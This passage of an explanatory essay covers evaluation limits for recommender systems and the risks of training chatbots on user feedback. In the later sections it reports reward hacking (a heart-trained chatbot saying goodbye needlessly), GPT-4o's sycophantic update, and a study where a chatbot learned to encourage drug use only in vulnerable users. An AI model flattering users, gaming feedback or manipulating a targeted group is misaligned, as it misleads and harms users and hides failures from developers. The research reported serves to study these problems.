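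$$f(u, i) = a_u x_i + b_u y_i.$$

If the table has rank 2, Lea's and Tom's ratings imply that everyone's rating for film C is the average of their ratings for A and B. Mia must therefore give film C a 4. But Sam could give film B a 1 and film C a 2.5, or film B a 5 and film C a 4.5, and both tables would be possible.

If a model predicts that Sam will give film B a 5, the prediction is right in one world and 4 stars too high in the other. The observed ratings are the same in both worlds, so any error estimate calculated from them is also the same. Giving extra weight to Sam's only rating doesn't help, because that rating is a 4 in both worlds.

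Nickel uses the k-core to describe who has enough ratings. The k-core is what remains after repeatedly removing people and films with fewer than $k$ remaining ratings. For $k = 2$, only Sam drops out. For $k = 3$, Mia, Sam and film C drop out first, which leaves Lea and Tom with two ratings each, so they drop out too and nothing remains. Lea rated three films but still falls outside the 3-core because too few people rated film C.

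### The lemma and the theorem

Let $L_f(h)$ be the true error of a model $h$ in world $f$, averaged over the target distribution, and let $\theta$ be any estimate of that error from the data. Nickel calls a setting test-valid, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a risk $\delta$, if there is at least one model for which

$$P_f\big(|\theta - L_f(h)| \leq \varepsilon\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the possible worlds. This is a low bar, since a single model is enough to meet it.

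Nickel's lemma assumes that all worlds of rank $k$ or less that fit the data are equally likely, and that every person-film pair counts equally in the true error. If even one person or film is outside the k-core, the probability above is zero for every model, estimate and $\varepsilon$. This holds for squared error and several other common losses.

Sam's row shows why. Ratings in the lemma have no upper or lower limit, so Sam's rating for film B could be any number. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between $-r$ and $r$. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true error only if the rating falls in a range of some fixed width $w$. The probability of this is at most $w/(2r)$, which approaches zero as $r$ grows.

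The theorem limits how many people can be inside the core. Each needs at least $k$ ratings, and in long-tailed data few people have that many. Among $n$ people, the expected number for whom testing can be valid is at most

$$n \, u(k) \, k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the tail thins out and $u(k)$ changes so slowly that it hardly matters. With values chosen to match Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, the share of users is $(8/k)^{2.38}$:

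| Rank of the possible worlds | Users for whom testing can be valid |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

These shares come from a fitted curve, not a count of real users. The curve starts at eight ratings per user, so the share at rank 8 is 100%. The shares are also upper limits, because a user with $k$ ratings can still be outside the k-core, as Lea was.

Nickel also argues that collecting more passive data would be far too slow. In an example with 10 million items and at least five observations of each, he estimates that reaching a randomly chosen item once would take $2 \times 10^{21}$ observations. That figure doesn't fit the example, because the stated curve gives an average of 8.3 observations per item, so about 83 million observations would already have reached every item at least five times. Nickel seems to have confused the spread of observation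 counts with each item's chance of being drawn.

In the same example, the figure of more than 9.9 million items with fewer than 100 observations is correct. If new observations were spread like the old ones, raising the minimum from 5 to 100 would take about 20 times as much data. That is expensive but possible. However, collecting more data the same way would not help with items that the process never reaches.

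### The MovieLens experiment

To see how much possible worlds can differ, Nickel built 100 tables of roughly rank 50 that almost exactly matched the ratings in MovieLens 100K, a standard dataset of 100,000 film ratings. Across pairs of these tables, the median difference in unobserved ratings ranged from 23% to 49% of the scale, or about 0.9 to 2 stars on a scale from 1 to 5.

The tables aren't typical, because the procedure rewarded each new table for being far from the earlier ones. A rank-50 table for the dataset's 943 people and 1,682 films also has a lot of freedom, with about 129,000 adjustable numbers, more than there are ratings. But the procedure kept ratings within the normal scale, so the disagreement between tables doesn't depend on the unlimited ratings the lemma allows.

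Some groups have fewer ratings than others, so a test can be less informative for them. If technicians and homemakers have equally complex tastes, testing at rank 60 could be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers. The dataset has 27 technicians and just seven homemakers, so the 14% is one person, which is very weak evidence about homemakers in general.

### How much depends on the assumptions

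The lemma counts every pair of person and film equally, although most people never watch most films. Suppose 95% of a recommender's requests come from well-covered users, and it is wrong for them 4% of the time. Its overall error is then between 3.8% and 8.8%, however often it is wrong for everyone else. A company that cares only about overall error may find that good enough.

This defence is weaker if the product is meant to change what people do. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, object that tests on past records reward a recommender for finding items that users found anyway, rather than better ones. A good recommender should be able to judge the films that Sam has never come across.

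Real ratings also fall within a fixed range. If Sam's rating for film B must be between 1 and 5, a prediction of 3 can't be off by more than 2, so the probability in the lemma doesn't have to be zero. Nickel outlines an extension to scales with a fixed range but doesn't fully prove it.

In practice, some worlds are also more likely than others. Sam's tastes probably resemble other people's, and recommenders depend on such similarities. But people who rate few films may differ from those who rate many, and the company can't check whether they do without ratings it doesn't have. Nickel assumes so little because a test shouldn't depend on the assumptions it is supposed to check. This reasoning holds even if the lemma's exact conditions don't.

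Nickel also assumes that ratings contain no noise. Allowing for people who change their minds wouldn't make the test valid, because possible worlds would then only need to match the observed ratings approximately, so more of them would fit.

More surprisingly, the lemma's proof doesn't use how the ratings were collected. Even a random sample would fail if it left someone with fewer than $k$ ratings. Yet random samples give good estimates of average error, and so did reweighting in Schnabel and colleagues' experiment. The results differ because Nickel holds the data fixed and considers many possible worlds, while Schnabel and colleagues hold the world fixed and consider the many sets of ratings that could have been revealed. If every rating has a known, non-zero chance of being revealed, the reweighted estimate is right on average, though it can be imprecise when the chances are very uneven.

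With passive data, nobody knows those chances, and some may be zero. Reweighting therefore replaces an assumption about people's tastes with one about how the data arose. Nickel's claim that no estimator can work is too strong if we have good grounds for either assumption. Without such grounds, a test score can't settle the matter.

### Do test scores mislead in practice?

Later work has tested the practical worry more than the theorem. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked recommenders twice, once by their scores on ordinary held-out records and once by much fuller feedback that researchers had collected on purpose. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

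On MovieLens, the fuller feedback came from 51 users who said how interested they were in films that several algorithms had recommended. The highest tau was 0.43, which means about 72% of pairs of models were in the same order. The best model for short lists of recommendations never ranked higher than 23rd on the ordinary tests.

In KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos, the fuller feedback covered 99.6% of the possible pairs of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. For every test design, the ordinary test's ranking of the models correlated negatively with the ranking from the fuller feedback (tau from −0.17 to −0.59), so the ordinary tests tended to rank the worse models higher. Parajuli and colleagues warn that they treated viewing time as a rating, that their test ignored the order of events, and that they didn't isolate the cause of this result.

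How videos reached users and how the test scored the models are likelier explanations for the KuaiRec result than a shortage of observations. Users in the larger dataset, from which the models learned, had watched about 1,750 videos each on average. The result is good evidence that a held-out score can mislead, but it doesn't confirm Nickel's theorem.

### Does the argument extend to language models?

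Nickel applies the argument to question answering by treating facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Socrates, is a, human). People write far more about some subjects than others, so many subjects appear in only a few of the observed facts. A test made from published facts might be a poor measure of a model's accuracy on unpublished ones.

The proof doesn't yet cover this case properly, because it is for two-way tables and Nickel leaves most three-way tables to future work. Facts are also either true or false, so the argument needs the extension to limited scales, which is unfinished. Counting every triple equally makes little sense here, because almost all random combinations are false and a model could score well by always answering "false". Engineers can also look up many facts that are missing from a test, whereas only Sam can supply Sam's opinion of a film.

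A similar problem arises when developers ask people which of several answers they prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of the people. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values. People can't choose an answer they never see, so developers can't tell from their choices how many would have preferred it.

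Instructing a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the 15% to 60%. These percentages are approximate because another language model judged which values the answers expressed, but the increase is large. Developers can therefore fill some gaps by planning which answers to show.

### What a small planned sample adds

A company can keep training on passive data if it tests the model on a planned sample. Nickel gives the standard guarantee for $m$ test cases drawn independently from the target distribution. If each error is between 0 and 1, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the test error differs from the true error by at most

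$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 1,000 photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 4.3 percentage points. About 18,400 photographs would reduce it to 1 point. The guarantee holds for any model and any training data, and the number of test photographs needed doesn't depend on how many are in the albums. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the labels.

Planned samples of this kind exist for recommenders. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) uses a music dataset with 311,704 ratings of items that users chose and 54,000 of randomly selected ones. The random ratings cover only 0.35% of all user-item pairs. The researchers used 5% of the random ratings to correct a model trained on the self-selected ones, 5% to tune it and 90% to test it. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found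 a large gap between results on self-selected and random ratings.

A random sample gives the average error across all users, but it may include none of Sam's ratings. A company can use Nickel's k-core to help decide whom to ask next. If Sam rated film B, that would bring Sam into the 2-core and, if the ratings matrix has rank 2, also determine Sam's rating for film C. The company can find such gaps without knowing the missing ratings. It can try to bring everyone into a higher core, or choose a plausible rank and bring as many people as possible into the core for that rank.

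Nickel leaves the design of such methods to future work. Said and colleagues consider targeted collection promising but probably hard to scale. People who have given the fewest ratings may also be the least willing to give more. Any ratings they do give should be kept out of the random test sample, since they would skew its average.

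## Clicks and thumbs-up as training labels

Companies that run chatbots receive feedback from their users every day without planning a sample. Some users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers, or edit a draft. Many more write another message, which may contain a complaint or a thank-you. These reactions are natural labels, and all three problems of passive data can affect them at once.

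### From a reaction to a reward

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on user reactions. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

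Most answers get no reaction, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this with the heart that users can add to its chatbot's answers:

1. The researchers collected a million answers from real conversations and labelled each one 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't.
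2. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation and the answer.
3. The chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the best score.
4. On other prompts, it trained in the same way with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

If users choose between two answers instead, the reward model learns to score the chosen one higher. The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, is

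$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Edits and follow-up messages must be interpreted first, for example by a language model that sorts messages into praise, complaints and neither.

### Who reacts

Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and help with personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The other 99.9% of messages were labeled 0, although many of the users who received them may have been satisfied.

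The people who give praise also differ between services. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two public collections of chatbot conversations. In LMSYS, where people mainly test models against each other, the prompts that led to praise were worse written than random ones. In WildChat, where people got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations, the prompts that led to praise were better written than random ones. In both collections, these prompts were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for not refusing inappropriate requests. The comparisons are rough, because the language model used to identify praise classified only 55% of messages correctly in a hand-labelled set.

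### Failures that users don't mention

Complaints are also an incomplete record of failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined a random sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, drawn after removing immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests. Three language models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing.

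It found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Users reacted to the failure in 12%, and in the remaining 9% they reacted to some problems but missed others. Potts and Sudhof sort the unnoticed failures into eight types, and a conversation can belong to several:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The conversation stops before the user's problem is solved |
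| Silent mismatch | The answer is plausible but serves a different goal from the user's |
| Confidence trap | The model is confidently wrong and the user accepts the answer |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the original request |
| Death spiral | The model repeats much the same answer despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The model contradicts an earlier answer without admitting it |
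| Partial recovery | Someone corrects a mistake, but part of the request remains unmet |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal isn't met and no other type explains why |

The walkaway was the most common type, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Only 10 conversations were mystery failures.

The 79% figure is partly due to the fact that users wrote only one message in 63% of the conversations, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. It is also hard to tell whether a user who leaves has given up or succeeded, since people also leave when they have what they need.

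The failure labels are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well when both worked from the summaries (a kappa of 0.84), but less well when they read the conversations themselves (0.62). Two models that read the same summary can both repeat a mistake in it, and Potts and Sudhof report agreement between models rather than accuracy against human labels.

Four newer models also answered 2,000 of the single-message prompts, and failures fell from 41.7% with the original models to under 10%. This is good evidence that newer models fail less often. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the test had no users who could react, so it is weak evidence about how often today's users complain.

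### What a heart or a thumbs-up means

If the photo app let people add a heart to pictures in the slideshow, a heart might mean that the person looks happy, that the place is beautiful, or that the user misses the grandmother in the picture. A thumbs-up for a chatbot is just as ambiguous, because the answer may have been correct, pleasant or flattering, or the user may just have finished.

Meta's experiment shows what a model can learn from such a label. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

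| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training increased the number of hearts users gave. But messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version that put the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developers wanted. The chatbots trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

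The reward model predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts that users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, so it was not a valid measure of whether an answer was good. Another possible cause of the fall in helpfulness is that more weight on hearts leaves less of the training effort for everything else.

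### Dangerous conversations barely move the average

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automatic, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to an AI. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Even if an update lost the approval of every user in those conversations, overall approval would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

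Real users may not disapprove of risky conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also found people who had sent messages Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared couldn't reflect that regret. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since the conversations rarely show what happened next.

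A model could also learn to treat a small group of users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-style feedback from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encourage them, while giving other users suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no clear change. The researchers had written the hints and the harmful preferences into the simulation, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

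### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company's second account, published on 2 May, adds that the update introduced an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

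Before the release, offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

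The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Of the three failures, the evidence is strongest for labels without a shared meaning. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the update's shift towards sycophancy. Its A/B tests also relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could reward flattery just as the training did. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

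Neither account describes the people who pressed the buttons or took part in the A/B tests, so we can only infer that they were unlike other users. We can also only infer that the averages hid rare dangerous conversations, because OpenAI mentions risks to mental health but gives no counts. The flattery itself can't have been very rare if a weekend of use revealed it.

### When learning from users helps

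Written feedback can say what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down can't. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message to work out which parts of an answer to change. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. For token $y_i$, with $x$ for the conversation so far and $o$ for the user's next message, the training signal is

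$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The unwanted words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so $A_i$ is negative and training discourages them. If the next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

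| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they come from ordinary conversations and require no hired raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method alone can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to make the model misbehave.

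Other results are mixed. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the new answers. With WildChat complaints, one of these models, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 instead of 6.38 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. It scored 23.4 instead of 28.0 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions.

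Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation may be at fault. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. This could help explain the WildBench result, since an AI judge scored that test too. However, another AI judge decided which problems were fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers (a kappa of 0.24).

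Feedback may also apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse for most people. An AI model classified only 48% of the complaints and corrections as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into corrections that any good answer needs, preferences that suit some situations, and content with nothing to learn from. Corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a separate component learns when to apply the preferences.

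Politeness is a harder problem because users may thank a model for a failed attempt. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts that users seemed happy with. In a simulated shop, three of five models collapsed after the first night because they had learned from failures that shoppers had thanked them for. For two weeks, a stricter way of judging reactions, which ignored thanks for effort, kept four of five models close to one trained on the true outcomes. Their scores then fell for unknown reasons, although few of the examples they had learned from were wrong.

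In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking correctly. They sincerely thanked it anyway, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. When it was trained on true outcomes instead, the rate still fell to 13%, so bad labels weren't the only problem. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

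### How developers check the signal

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first account of the episode, the company said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it collects and uses feedback. Neither of its accounts reports how well these planned changes work.

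Meta's researchers tried several weights on hearts and judged the moderate one the best balance. They checked that the reward model didn't simply prefer long answers, and they found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading conversations to see what had changed. They recommend using predicted hearts to decide on a release only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Adding another reward model isn't a complete safeguard. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. Automatic searches of conversations, like the one in their study, can find rare problems that don't show up in average ratings.

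Kongsilp advises ignoring unclear reactions and trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result. If a chatbot books flights, the company can compare the customer's thanks with the booking record. Relationship advice leaves no such record, so the company would have to survey a random sample of users weeks later, including people who never press a feedback button.
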